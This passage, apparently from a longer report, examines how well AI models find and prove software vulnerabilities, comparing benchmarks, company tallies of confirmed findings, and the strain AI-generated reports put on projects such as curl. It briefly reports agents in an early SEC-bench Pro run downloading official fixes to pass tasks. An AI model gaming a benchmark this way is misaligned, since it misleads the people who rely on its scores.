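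In the 10,000-function program, a filter this good would cut the 500 false alarms to about 25, and roughly a quarter of the remaining claims would be right. The reproducer did much better, but a filter can keep reports of logic errors that never cause a crash, so it makes sense to use both.

### Reproducing a flaw from a description

CyberGym is the test AI companies quote most often for this kind of work. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) collects 1,507 old vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects, all of them memory-safety errors that Google's fuzzing service had found. The agent receives the code from before the fix and a written description of the flaw, usually including its type, cause and rough location. It has to produce an input that crashes the old version but not the repaired one.

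CyberGym tells the model about the flaw, so a high score shows that the model can prove a flaw exists without having to find it. This is useful, because people need about five hours to reproduce a vulnerability from a public report. But every task contains a real flaw, so CyberGym can't measure how often a model would report a flaw in sound code.

In 2025 the best combinations solved about 20% of the tasks. By May 2026 Microsoft's system had reached 88.45% with generally available models. In September, according to Build Fast with AI, Google reported 86.2% for Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber. These scores leave little room to tell good systems apart, and some of the remaining failures are due to flaws in the test. Vague descriptions that named no function or file caused 82% of the failures in which Microsoft's system looked in the wrong part of the code.

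### Finding the flaw with less help

*SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) removes the description of the flaw. Its 344 flaws come from the JavaScript engines of Chrome and Firefox and from the Linux kernel. The agent learns which source files to look at, what type of flaw to expect and what sort of error the flaw should produce. It has 90 minutes to build a reproducer and may not use a fuzzer.

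GPT-5.5 solved 201 of the 344 (58%). It did far better on the kernel (77%) than on the two browser engines (48% and 44%), probably because a program can reach the kernel's code directly, while a web script has to get the engine into exactly the right internal state. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 39% of the kernel tasks, but 91% of those it finished in time. Scores have risen quickly since. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 79.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 85.4% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's numbers may be slightly higher than the researchers', since Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* lists 63.1% for GPT-5.5 rather than 58%.

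Lee and colleagues also checked by hand whether a crash meant that the model had reproduced the intended flaw. On Chrome's engine, Opus 4.6 submitted 927 candidate reproducers and solved 23 tasks. Almost none of the failed reproducers crashed the engine, so running them was enough to reject them. That supports the assumption above that requiring a reproducer removes most false alarms with little effort. Failures that do crash the engine are harder to reject. Opus 4.6 produced a crash in 42 of the tasks, but in 19 of them the crash was unrelated to the flaw in question.

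CyberGym's rule, that the input must crash the old version and not the repaired one, is too strict for these tasks. It would have rejected 204 of 464 valid solutions, sometimes because the repaired program stopped safely but with an error code, and sometimes because a closely related bug was still there. A language model that read the logs from the old, repaired and latest versions did better, with 99.1% precision and 97.2% recall against the researchers' own verdicts. CyberGym's flaws are of a different kind, so its own scores may be too low by a much smaller amount.

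In an early version of the test, the researchers ran every kernel reproducer with administrator rights. When they reran GPT-5.5's successes as an ordinary user, 49 of the 73 that should have worked failed. Those 49 still showed real bugs, but not vulnerabilities under the kernel's threat model.

The agents had internet access in the early runs, and some used it to download the official fix or the original reproducer. GPT-5.5 solved 122 of the 137 kernel tasks with internet access and 106 without it. The researchers changed the grading between the two runs, so cheating may not explain the whole difference.

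Newer tests cover the whole process, from finding a flaw to fixing it. In *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), an agent must find a flaw, prove it exists and write the fix. The test has 920 flaws from 139 projects, which typically have over 600,000 lines of code. Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026) also combines finding and patching. On November 5, a model called Wonder had the top score, 80.36%. *ZeroDayBench*, by Lau and colleagues (2026), tests whether agents can repair flaws they have not seen before. It has only 22 flaws, so each one changes a score by more than four points.

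### Planted flaws

Testers who plant flaws in code know all the planted ones, though the code may contain others. In the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US military's research agency, DARPA, the organisers planted flaws in copies of open-source programs. In the final, in August 2025, seven teams' systems searched and patched the code without human help. Together they found 54 planted flaws and fixed 43. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. No single system matched these combined totals.

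Several members of the winning team later joined Microsoft and helped build MDASH, the system with the high CyberGym score. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* describes how some of its agents look for flaws, others argue for and against each candidate, and a last group tries to trigger the flaw by running the code. MDASH found all 21 flaws planted in a Windows driver that Microsoft uses in job interviews, and reported no false positives. Microsoft had never published the driver, so no model could have memorised it.

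This is the best published result that counts both kinds of error, but it comes from one run on one small program. If each flaw were an independent trial, a system with a true recall of only 87% would still find all 21 about one time in twenty. The interview driver also has far more flaws than is normal for its size. It therefore hardly tests the problem in the example above, where there were 999 sound functions for every flawed one, so false alarms far outnumbered real findings.

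Planted flaws are also probably easier to find than natural ones. People can only plant mistakes they think of, and they tend to choose recognisable types, while the natural flaws left in well-reviewed code are those that reviewers and fuzzers have missed. *OpenAnt* (2026) cites earlier research in which models did substantially worse on realistic flaws than on artificial ones. The way people write artificial programs can also leave patterns that reveal whether the code is flawed, and *OpenAnt* names the OWASP Benchmark as an example. Such patterns may be why Sonnet 4's filtering looked so much better on that benchmark than on real Java projects.

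Microsoft therefore also tested MDASH on old versions of two Windows components. It rediscovered 96% of 28 flaws from the past five years in one, and all 7 in the other. Microsoft warns that these figures don't predict how many of the next flaws it would find. The old flaws may also have shaped the system that rediscovered them, because the team designed its agents after studying past vulnerabilities and their fixes, and wrote a special tool for proving flaws in the first component. Microsoft doesn't say how many false positives came with the rediscoveries, so the figures show recall but not precision.

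### Flaws a model may remember

A model may have learned about an old flaw from its training data, so Anthropic's researchers moved on from old Firefox flaws to unreported ones. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found base models, which are trained only to predict text, reproducing whole test questions and answers that were not in the prompt.

The usual remedy is to test on flaws published after the model's training data ends. *JavaVulBench* (2026), a collection of Java flaws, splits its tests at that date for each model and asks users to report a score for each part. OpenAI did something similar with ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the original version and 39.0% on a new version with flaws from June to August 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 78.5% to 5.5%.

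The drop is large, but it can't be attributed to memory alone, because the newer flaws may be harder. Wang and colleagues compared older and newer flaws in CyberGym in 2025 and saw no strong effect. Their newest flaws date from April 2025, though, so a model trained in 2026 could have read about all of them. Xiong and Zhang's filter still worked well on recent flaws, but filtering is a narrower task. *From Lab to Reality* (2025) reports less encouraging results for finding flaws by reading code. The models it covers found few of the recent Linux and Chromium vulnerabilities and could barely tell flawed functions from repaired ones.

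### From eight runs in a hundred

In May 2025 the security researcher Sean Heelan published an experiment on a use-after-free he had found by hand in the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. He ran OpenAI's o3 100 times on about 3,300 lines of the relevant code. It reported the flaw in 8 runs and a false finding in 28. Most of the other runs found nothing. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in 3 runs out of 100.

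Someone who didn't already know about the flaw would have needed 36 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it, and would also have received about 10 false reports. When Heelan gave o3 about 12,000 lines of code, it found the known flaw only once in 100 runs. But among the other reports he noticed a similar, previously unknown flaw, which the kernel's developers fixed.

A year later, GPT-5.5 solved 106 of the 137 kernel tasks in SEC-bench Pro, with one session per task. The flaws are different from those in Heelan's experiment, and in both tests the model was told where to look, but SEC-bench Pro is stricter because the model has to make the kernel fail. GPT-5.5 could also run the code, see that its idea was wrong and try again, which o3 could not do in Heelan's experiment. Some of the improvement surely comes from that ability, which would have helped o3 too.

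Lbath and colleagues see the same development across the field. They had AI agents search more than 50,000 sources and date each advance in finding, proving and patching flaws, then reviewed all 128 advances themselves. In early 2024, models mostly carried out single steps that people had laid out for them. By mid-2025, the first agents could find and prove flaws in real software without help, and by October 2025 they could also write and check patches. Agents built on models that anyone can download became able to find and prove flaws without help in April 2026. On twelve security benchmarks, these downloadable models match the scores of the best closed models about eight months later.

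## How many findings on real code hold up when checked

Nobody has a list of the flaws in live code, so the only way to learn how often a model's findings in such code are right is to check them one by one. Several companies have done this and published the results. The share of findings that held up ranges from about one in seven to more than nine in ten. Part of that gap comes from real progress and part from the companies counting different things.

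Semgrep, a security company, ran two coding agents on 11 large open-source web applications written in Python, and its researchers checked the findings by hand. According to its *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025), Anthropic's Claude Code found 46 real vulnerabilities, 14% of the flaws it reported, and OpenAI's Codex found 21, or 18%. The researchers had to dismiss roughly 380 false reports to get these 67 real ones. Running the same instruction on the same application three times gave 3, 6 and then 11 findings.

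Semgrep had a commercial interest in a poor result because it sells a static analysis tool, which competes with asking a model to read the code. But 14% of findings holding up is not surprising when agents can report a suspicion without proving it and the code has far more sound functions than flawed ones.

### Anthropic's count, step by step

Anthropic's public tally, updated on November 2, 2026, gives a rate of 94.2%. It is the most detailed count that any company publishes.

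The tally starts with the candidate findings that Anthropic's models produce. Some candidates go to one of six outside security firms, which reproduces the fault, decides whether it is a real bug, grades its severity and writes the report for the project's maintainers. Anthropic sends others directly to the maintainers without that check, sometimes at their request. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) announced a formal service for direct reporting in October. Projects that join the service, which Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* describes as an optional fast track, get reports as soon as the models produce them.

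| Step | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate findings | 37,966 | |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 | 16.8% of candidates |
| Judged valid by those firms | 6,009 | 94.2% of those reviewed |
| Reported after review | 1,862 | 31.0% of those judged valid |
| Reported without outside review | 3,225 | 8.5% of candidates |
| Reported in total | 5,087 | 13.4% of candidates |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | 71.5% of those reported |
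| Patched | 629 | 12.4% of those reported |

Anthropic had passed on 31% of the 6,009 confirmed findings to maintainers by the reviewed route. Maintainers received 5,087 reports in total, but 63% of these had skipped the outside check, so dividing 5,087 by 6,009 would wrongly suggest that Anthropic had passed on 85% of the confirmed findings. Anthropic warns that the reports that skipped the check may contain false positives, although its headline calls all 5,087 "vulnerabilities".

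The firms confirmed another 4,147 findings that Anthropic did not send by the reviewed route. Anthropic blames limited capacity for the delay. Some presumably never needed a report because someone else had already sent one.

"Acknowledged" means only that a maintainer responded, possibly to reject the report. "Patched" means that the maintainers released a fix, whether or not they ever replied, so the number patched should be compared with all 5,087 reports. The tally also lists 733 public identifiers, more than the number of patches. This can happen because one flaw can have both a CVE and a GitHub advisory, and either can appear before the fix.

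Only 1.7% of the candidates have led to a known patch. Nobody outside Anthropic has looked at most of the others, so the lack of a known patch doesn't mean they are worthless.

### The growing queue

Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* gives the same counts as of May 22, 2026, when there were 23,019 candidates and the outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of them. Over the next five months or so, the firms reviewed about 190 findings a week, while the models added about 640. The number without an outside review grew from 21,119 to 31,590. At that pace, the firms would need more than three years to review the rest even if the models stopped searching.

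The share of reports that maintainers had acknowledged fell from 91% in May to 71% in November. Part of the fall may be because nobody has had time to answer recent reports, but it also fits what maintainers told Anthropic. Anthropic wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on its programme to give Mythos Preview to selected organisations, that some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly because they needed time to design fixes.

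The same update offers three reasons why so few reports had led to patches by May. It was early in the 90-day period that Anthropic gives maintainers before publishing. Some projects fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic has to look for the fixes itself, using Claude. The maintainers were also overloaded.

Lack of time no longer explains much of the gap between reports and patches. Maintainers had received 1,596 reports by May 22, so 90 days had passed for all of them by August 20. Even if all 629 patches known in November fixed flaws from that first batch, about 60% of the batch would still have no known patch. Unannounced fixes could account for some of these, but overload among maintainers is probably a large reason. Anthropic says a severe bug takes two weeks to patch on average, but an average over patched bugs would leave out those still waiting.

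Anthropic has published a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a finding's details, for each of 7,349 findings that it has reported or plans to report. The hash reveals nothing about the flaw, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that it matches. This makes it hard to add or rewrite findings afterwards, but it doesn't show that a finding is correct. Anthropic marks the findings it withdraws.

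### What the 94.2% measures

Anthropic calls its 94.2% a "true positive rate". Statisticians use that term for recall, but Anthropic's figure measures precision, so it does not mean that the models missed only 6% of the flaws. Nobody knows how many they missed. Semgrep used the same label for its 14% and called the other 86% a "false positive rate", though this does not mean that the agents flagged 86% of the sound code.

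The 94.2% rate also includes real bugs that somebody had already reported or that the maintainers will probably never fix. Anthropic counts them because it learns what the maintainers think only after they have received the report. But this makes 94.2% a rate for bugs, and the rate for vulnerabilities must be lower. The difference can be large. Mozilla judged 100% of the February Firefox reports to be real bugs, but only 20% to be vulnerabilities. Anthropic calls the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact, though a slow one.

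### Why the rate does not extend to the rest

Anthropic sends the firms the findings it considers most severe first, so the ones they have reviewed are not a random sample. It would therefore be unreasonable to apply the 94.2% rate to the 31,590 candidates without an outside review and estimate that they include nearly 30,000 more real bugs.

The May figures show how uneven the selection was. The model had rated 27% of its candidates high or critical (6,202 of 23,019). Reviewers had checked 1,752 of these, while the total for findings of every severity was 1,900. So about 92% of the reviewed findings came from the top 27% of the list, and reviewers had checked fewer than 1% of the medium and low ones. (The match is not exact, because Anthropic's staff assessed a few of the 1,752 themselves.)

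If *q* is the unknown share of the remaining candidates that are real, then the share of all 37,966 that are real is

overall share = 0.158 + 0.832*q*

The first number is the 6,009 confirmed bugs divided by all the candidates, and the second is the fraction of candidates that no outside firm has reviewed. The overall share of candidates that are real bugs is 91% if 90% of the unreviewed ones are real, and 57% if only half are. The published figures are compatible with both.

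Echo, a software security company that compiled the May totals, suspects that the reviewed findings were the strongest ones, so their confirmation rate is a poor guide to the rest. This is plausible, since a model often gives its highest grades to the flaws it has demonstrated. But some evidence suggests that the rate for the rest would not be much lower. Subtracting the severe findings from the May totals leaves about 148 reviewed findings that the model had rated medium or low, and the firms confirmed about 139 of them, or 94%. Between May and November the firms confirmed 96% of the findings they reviewed, slightly more than before. If they had used up the good candidates by May, the rate should have fallen. However, the 148 are few and may not be typical, and the later rate may have stayed high because newer models kept adding candidates to the top of the list.

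Anthropic could largely settle this by having the firms check 400 candidates chosen at random from the 31,590. That would be enough to estimate the share of real bugs to within about five percentage points. It would take the firms about two weeks at their recent pace.

### Real, but less serious than claimed

The reviewers also checked the severity ratings of the 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be valid, but confirmed only 1,094 (62.4% of the total) as high or critical. The other 493 valid findings were less serious than the model had rated them.

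Anthropic then applied the 62.4% to all 6,202 findings that the model had rated high or critical, and estimated that nearly 3,900 of them would prove to be severe. People had confirmed 1,094. This estimate is safer than one that applies a rate to the whole list, because the reviewers had already covered 28% of this group, but it still assumes that the other 72% are similar. If the reviewers checked the critical findings before the high ones, the rest might hold up less well.

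Severity grades fell further once findings were published. Of the advisories published by May, 27 had CVEs. Help Net Security reports that the model rated eight of these critical, but only one kept that grade when maintainers and independent scorers assessed them. The model overstated the severity of 13 of the 27 and understated one. It rated a flaw in Temporal, a system for running automated workflows, as critical, while the maintainers scored it 2.3 out of 10. An attacker would already need a privileged internal credential to use the flaw, a requirement that is hard to see from the source code alone.

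These errors matter even when every bug is real, because people use the grades to decide what to check first. If the model overrates one finding, a more dangerous one can end up being checked later.

### Where the false findings come from

Cloudflare, whose network sits in front of millions of internet applications, tried Mythos Preview on more than fifty of its own code repositories. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains better than any of the counts why models produce false findings, but it gives no confirmation rate.

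According to Cloudflare, a model asked for bugs will report some whether or not the code has any. Findings hedged with words like "potentially" or "could in theory" vastly outnumber the solid ones, and each takes time to dismiss. Cloudflare also consistently saw more false positives in projects written in memory-unsafe languages. A model can plausibly suspect many memory errors in C or C++ code, whereas the Rust compiler rules out most such errors before the program runs.

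Cloudflare tunes its system to over-report so that it misses fewer flaws, then filters the results. One agent tries to disprove each finding and cannot add its own. Other agents merge findings with the same cause and check whether an outsider's input can reach a flaw in shared code. A false-positive rate measured before these stages would depend more on Cloudflare's settings than on the model. The rate after them would be more useful to a maintainer, and it would depend on the filters as much as on the model.

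Cloudflare's staff saw fewer hedged findings and clearer steps for reproducing a fault with Mythos Preview than with earlier models. Other leading models they ran through the same system found a fair number of the same bugs, but often stopped before showing that anyone could exploit them.

The only numbers from this trial come from Anthropic, which makes the model. It reports that Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity, and that Cloudflare's team considers the model's false-positive rate better than that of human testers. Anthropic gives no rate for either, so the comparison is an impression, though from people well placed to judge.

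### Checking before anything is sent

In Patch the Planet, a joint effort of OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits, engineers review findings before reporting them. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) counted 37 merged patches in June, along with 51 public issues, 19 of them already closed with a fix. The firm warned that these public figures undercounted the work. Its running tally has since reached 2,036 "potential bugs reported" in 70 codebases.

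The total of 2,036 consists of 466 findings with a merged fix, 213 with a fix waiting for the maintainers, and 1,357 labelled "reported + confirmed". Trail of Bits says that the total includes reports that people closed during triage. Since every report is in one of these three groups, the 1,357 are probably all the reports that have no fix yet, whether or not the maintainers confirmed them. If so, a confirmation rate can't be worked out from the tally.

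The number of findings in the published list also depends heavily on what counts as one bug. More than a hundred entries concern Scapy, a Python tool for building and capturing network packets, and a great many of those say that unusual traffic stops a capture. Some titles are nearly identical. These entries may describe separate mistakes in similar code, each needing its own fix, or some may be duplicates. Cloudflare's system would merge any that share a cause, so it could produce a much smaller total from the same search.

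In a pilot, GitHub and its parent company, Microsoft, tried to remove as much of this noise as possible before maintainers saw anything. They reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 private reports to six projects, according to GitHub's *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (2026). A Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), describes the steps. Microsoft's security models scanned the code of AutoGPT, Caddy, Express, FastMCP, ImageMagick and Netty. GitHub's security team removed duplicates, and seven Microsoft researchers then confirmed each remaining problem by hand and worked out a fix, spending about two days on each project.

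At most about 5% of the raw findings became reports, but this figure does not measure the models' precision, because some of the rest were duplicates and the companies have not published how many were false, harmless or less urgent. The short time per project also suggests that automated checks removed most of the raw findings before the researchers started.

By November 15 the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws. An ImageMagick maintainer said just reading and understanding a security report used to take 30 minutes to an hour, and that reports with verified advice made the work much more efficient. A maintainer of Netty, a library for writing network programs, said the bottleneck was now the maintainers' limited time to fix flaws, rather than finding them.

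Microsoft used the same search system, MDASH, on the Linux kernel. *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026) lists 33 CVEs and 38 merged fixes from the 59 reports. Eight of the flaws came with a demonstration that an ordinary user could take full control of the machine.

| Search | Reports sent | Fixed | Share | Meaning of "fixed" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, open-source projects | 5,087 | 629 | 12% | Fix released |
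| Trail of Bits, Patch the Planet | 2,036 | 466 | 23% | Fix merged into the code |
| 商傳媒 on the GitHub and Microsoft pilot | 99 | 55 | 56% | Fixed by the maintainers |
| Zhang, Linux kernel | 59 | 38 | 64% | Fix merged into the code |

Smaller batches have higher shares, probably in part because of the careful checking, and a proposed fix must help as well. The last column also matters. Only 14 of the pilot's 55 fixes had reached an official release by mid-November, so by Anthropic's definition the pilot's share would be 14%, close to Anthropic's 12%. The pilot's reports may have had less time to get through a release, though, which would lower its 14%. Projects also differ, since a well-staffed project can merge fixes that would sit for months in one run by a single volunteer.

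### Questions to ask about any count

The reliability of a verdict on a finding depends on who gave it. A model's own verdict is the weakest evidence. A company's staff know the work but want it to succeed, while a hired firm is more independent but knows the project less well than its maintainers do. The maintainers of curl accepted only one of Mythos Preview's five findings in their code as a vulnerability. Maintainers can be wrong too, and a tired volunteer may close a valid report because it resembles earlier bad ones. Agreement between a firm and the maintainers is therefore stronger evidence than either verdict alone. Anthropic's tally is useful here because it records severity grades from the model, the firm and the maintainers separately.

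A reported total may cover all bugs or only vulnerabilities, and it may include flaws that someone had already reported. Two findings with one cause may count once or twice. Mozilla's April releases have the opposite problem from the Scapy list, because they group 316 bugs under three CVEs. The number of times the model searched the same code also matters, because Semgrep got 3, 6 and 11 findings from identical instructions.

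The meaning of a confirmation rate depends on how the judges chose which findings to check. If they checked everything, as Mozilla did with the 112 Firefox reports, the rate describes the whole batch. If they checked a random sample, it describes the batch with a margin of error. If they started with the most promising or most severe findings, it describes only those. A count of confirmed flaws, like AISLE's 12 in OpenSSL, gives no rate without the number of findings checked.

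The number of findings that maintainers have fixed by a given date is a useful measure, because a fix is good evidence that the people responsible for the code thought the problem worth their time. A low number can mean that the findings were weak, the maintainers were overworked or the reports were sent only recently, so the count should be given with the date the reports went out. Fixes need checking too. When Cloudflare let a model write its own patches, a few of them fixed the original bug but broke something else that the code depended on.

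## What unchecked reports do to the projects that receive them

Anthropic, Microsoft and Trail of Bits pay people to check many of their models' findings before a maintainer sees them. Most people who run a model on someone else's code have no one to do this, and many send whatever the model writes. The curl project has the fullest record of how these reports affect a project.

### Curl's bounty and its end

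Many programs use curl's library, libcurl, to transfer data. Phones, cars, televisions and game consoles hold perhaps 30 billion copies of it. Daniel Stenberg founded the project almost thirty years ago and works on it full-time. In 2025 the security team had seven members, and Stenberg thought his colleagues might have only three hours a week for curl. His blog posts, from *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (January 2026) to *curl on OSS-Scanner* (November 2026), describe the reports the team receives.

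The curl project opened its bug bounty in April 2019. By the autumn of 2024 it had received 477 reports, of which the team confirmed 73 (15%) as vulnerabilities and another 92 (19%) as ordinary bugs. Nearly all the rest were not bugs, but the team could usually dismiss a bad report in a few minutes. Stenberg worried more about long, well-argued reports that were wrong, because they took much longer to refute. Security reports come before all other work at curl, so enough of these long reports could stop everything else.

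In the first half of 2025 the team received about two reports a week, and by early July it had confirmed only about 5% of that year's reports as vulnerabilities. Stenberg classed about 20% of them as "AI slop", a common name for worthless text that people mass-produce with AI. The slop alone can't explain the fall in the confirmation rate, which would have been about 12% if the other 80% of reports had been as good as before. Stenberg suspects that AI had misled many of those reporters too, but that they hid it better.

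Each report took three or four people perhaps half an hour each, and sometimes as long as three hours, for a total of 1.5 to 12 hours of work. The team had to assess six or seven reports to find one real vulnerability when 15% were confirmed, and twenty when 5% were. Even at 1.5 hours per report, the work per real vulnerability rose from 10 hours to 30.

The team tried several deterrents. In May 2025 Stenberg announced that every reporter would have to say whether they had used AI, and that the project would instantly ban anyone who sent slop. In the same announcement, he said curl had not yet received a single valid report made with AI's help (quoted in Willison, 2025).

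Asking reporters whether they had used AI worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting it, according to *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026), an account of a talk Stenberg gave in February. People the project banned could open a new account the next day. Publicly ridiculing them helped a little, but the reports kept coming, including one about a function that curl does not contain. Stenberg considered charging a fee for each report but decided against it because international payments and refunds would create more work, and because a fee would put off some people with real findings.

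On 1 February 2026 curl stopped paying for reports. Its rewards had ranged from $500 for a low-severity flaw to $10,000 for a critical one, and Stenberg believes the top prize is why so many reporters called their findings critical. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project said the bounty gave people "too strong incentives" to make up problems. In nearly seven years the bounty had paid out more than $100,000 and brought in 87 confirmed vulnerabilities.

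### From invented reports to too many real ones

Three days after the bounty ended, Stenberg wrote that closing it might not make much difference. In March the project returned to HackerOne, which it had left for GitHub when the bounty ended, but without offering rewards. At about the same time, invented reports stopped being a problem, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), and the confirmation rate was back at 15–16%. But reports were arriving about twice as often as in 2025.

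Better models are a more plausible main cause than the end of the bounty. Stenberg asked on the social network Mastodon whether others had noticed the same trend, and people from 27 other projects said they had, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel. The poll was informal, and people who had noticed the trend had more reason to answer. Still, so many projects are unlikely to have seen the same trend because one project stopped paying.

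In late May, around the time of the annual meeting described in Stenberg's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), curl was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the rate of 2024. The team confirmed 15% of reports, the same rate as before the slop, but at thirty reports a month that meant four or five vulnerabilities, up from about one. In April Stenberg had expected curl to publish close to 50 CVEs in 2026, and a month later he expected at least 60.

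A true report takes a lot of work, because the team has to see it through every step up to the advisory and work out which version introduced the flaw. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, the slides for an October talk, Stenberg (2026) says each issue takes hours to days, with most of that time spent before the fix. In May he was working on reports almost every day, on top of his usual 50-hour weeks, and his wife voiced concern about his hours for the first time.

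In July the curl team accepted no vulnerability reports. It posted a notice on HackerOne asking people to come back in August, and Stenberg ignored the one report that reached his private address. The maintainers reviewed waiting features, improved the documentation and took holidays. Stenberg called the pause possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The CVE programme had warned him that curl must respond to some critical vulnerabilities within 72 hours, but no such case came up. Several other projects also took a break.

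Stenberg doubted that attackers had gained anything from the pause, but he did not know. A quiet month is weak evidence that they hadn't, because someone who found a serious flaw in July could have kept it secret. On 15 September a researcher at Anthropic reported a use-after-free that could let a malicious server run commands on the machine of someone uploading a file to it. An attack would rarely succeed, but the team rated the flaw high severity, the first such rating since October 2023, and released the next version two weeks early. If the researcher had tried to report it at the start of July, the report would have waited a month.

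In the autumn curl joined Anthropic's scanning service, and on 5 November it received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. The team confirmed five as vulnerabilities, judged 36 to be ordinary bugs, and found that three were not bugs. The last claim had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about. Although 91% of the claims identified real vulnerabilities or bugs, Stenberg found them so trivial that he may reconsider taking part.

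Curl's security team was the judge in every row of this table.

| Reports to curl | Volume | Vulnerabilities | Other real bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to autumn 2024 | 477 in total | 15% | 19% |
| First half of 2025 | About 2 a week | About 5% | Not published |
| 2026, before November | More than 1 a day by late May | 15–16% (April) | About 43% |
| Anthropic's batch, November 2026 | 45 in one email | 11% | 80% |

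The share of reports that described a real problem of some kind rose from about 34% before the slop to nearly 60% in 2026. The team raised its threshold for a low-severity vulnerability during the autumn, which partly explains the 11% in the last row.

### False reports and true reports

False reports waste a team's time, and testing findings before sending them can prevent most of that waste. Testing doesn't help with true reports, which can arrive faster than a team can deal with them. True reports also take longer to handle, because they lead to a fix and an advisory, while the team can close a false report once someone refutes it.

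Stenberg said in 2025 that each report takes 1.5 to 12 hours, so seven reports a week take about 10 to 84 hours. He has 50 hours a week and his six colleagues have three each, a total of 68 hours that must also cover all other work on curl. If the weekly reports take more hours than the team has, the backlog grows every week. Stenberg says that a list of possible security problems beyond the team's control is itself a strain.

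### What a cheap scan costs the reader

In his October slides Stenberg quotes an estimate by Contrast Security, a company that sells security software. A model scanned a business application of 1.8 million lines for $315 in usage fees and produced 3,560 findings, 1,000 of which it rated high severity. At half an hour per finding, triage would take 1,780 hours, or about 44 working weeks for one engineer. Contrast Security puts the cost at $128,000, or about $72 an hour. Triage would therefore cost about 400 times as much as the scan.

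The scan costs nine cents per finding and the triage $36, so the cost of finding a real vulnerability depends almost entirely on the triage:

cost per real vulnerability ≈ cost of triaging one finding / confirmation rate

Each real vulnerability would cost about $240 at a confirmation rate of 15% and about $720 at 5%. A model with fewer false positives would lower these costs, but a cheaper model would hardly change them.

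Contrast Security has an interest in making a plain AI scan look expensive, and it assumed the half hour per finding rather than measuring it. The estimate could be too high, because few companies would read every finding. Reading only the 1,000 high-severity ones would take 500 hours and cost $36,000, though models often get the severity wrong. A company could also make the model produce a reproducer for each claim before anyone reads it. But the estimate could also be too low. Christopher Robinson's figure is two to eight hours per report, and even at two hours the triage would take 7,120 hours.

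In this example, the company that ordered the scan also pays for the triage. If an outsider ran the same scan on an open-source project and reported every finding, the outsider would pay $315 and the maintainers would do the 1,780 hours of work. That would take six volunteers, each working three hours a week, almost two years.

### Google, other bounties and the Linux kernel

Google's recent experience looks like curl's in 2025. Since 2022 it has run a bounty for the open-source software it releases, including the programming language Go and the web framework Angular. In March 2026 its staff complained that many AI-written reports contained made-up ways to trigger a flaw or described bugs with little effect on security, according to CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026). The article describes Google's response as an end to AI-generated submissions, but Google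 said it would require stronger proof.

That did not solve the problem, and on 1 October Google stopped accepting reports of vulnerabilities in the software itself because automated submissions had risen sharply and "the vast majority" were not valid (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). Google will still process reports it received before that date, may accept some through its separate bounty for Google Cloud, and has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027. It gave no figures, so nobody outside the company can calculate what share of reports were confirmed. For months before the pause, Google had praised AI for making bug hunting more productive (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*).

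Other bounties have closed for different reasons. Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, suspended payments because it received so many invalid AI-written reports, according to heise online's *Due to AI*. It now accepts only findings that the reporter has verified by hand and can prove with screenshots. The Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that had paid curl's rewards for years, stopped taking submissions at the end of March. HackerOne said AI-assisted researchers were finding flaws faster than open-source projects could fix them, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. The JavaScript platform Node.js relied on that money, so it stopped paying rewards too. Curl had closed its bounty two months earlier, but it would have lost its funder anyway.

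The surge in reports did not reach every project at once. In 2025, the number of reports to curl rose sharply, but HackerOne saw no meaningful increase at Ruby, Node.js or Rails. In March 2026, as curl's reports were improving, other volunteers told Axios that AI agents were filling their inboxes with reports that lacked specific details.

The Linux kernel's maintainers have changed their view of AI-generated reports, much as Stenberg did. *Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that one maintainer, Greg Kroah-Hartman, noticed a shift from low-quality AI submissions to "real reports". The maintainers then had to deal with duplicates, which they now steer away from their private security list, according to *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026). The evidence for this improvement is mostly the maintainers' impression, since the kernel has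 no published confirmation rate like curl's.

### What surveys and larger studies add

*AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports the results of a Linux Foundation survey of 234 open-source contributors and maintainers. Respondents estimated that about a quarter of the code changes submitted to their projects are low-quality or AI-generated. In projects with more than 50 contributors, the estimate was close to a third, and maintainers there worried more about burnout than about code quality. About a third of projects have a policy allowing AI-assisted contributions, and a tenth ban them. One contributor in five never mentions having used AI, so the failure of curl's question to reporters is unsurprising.

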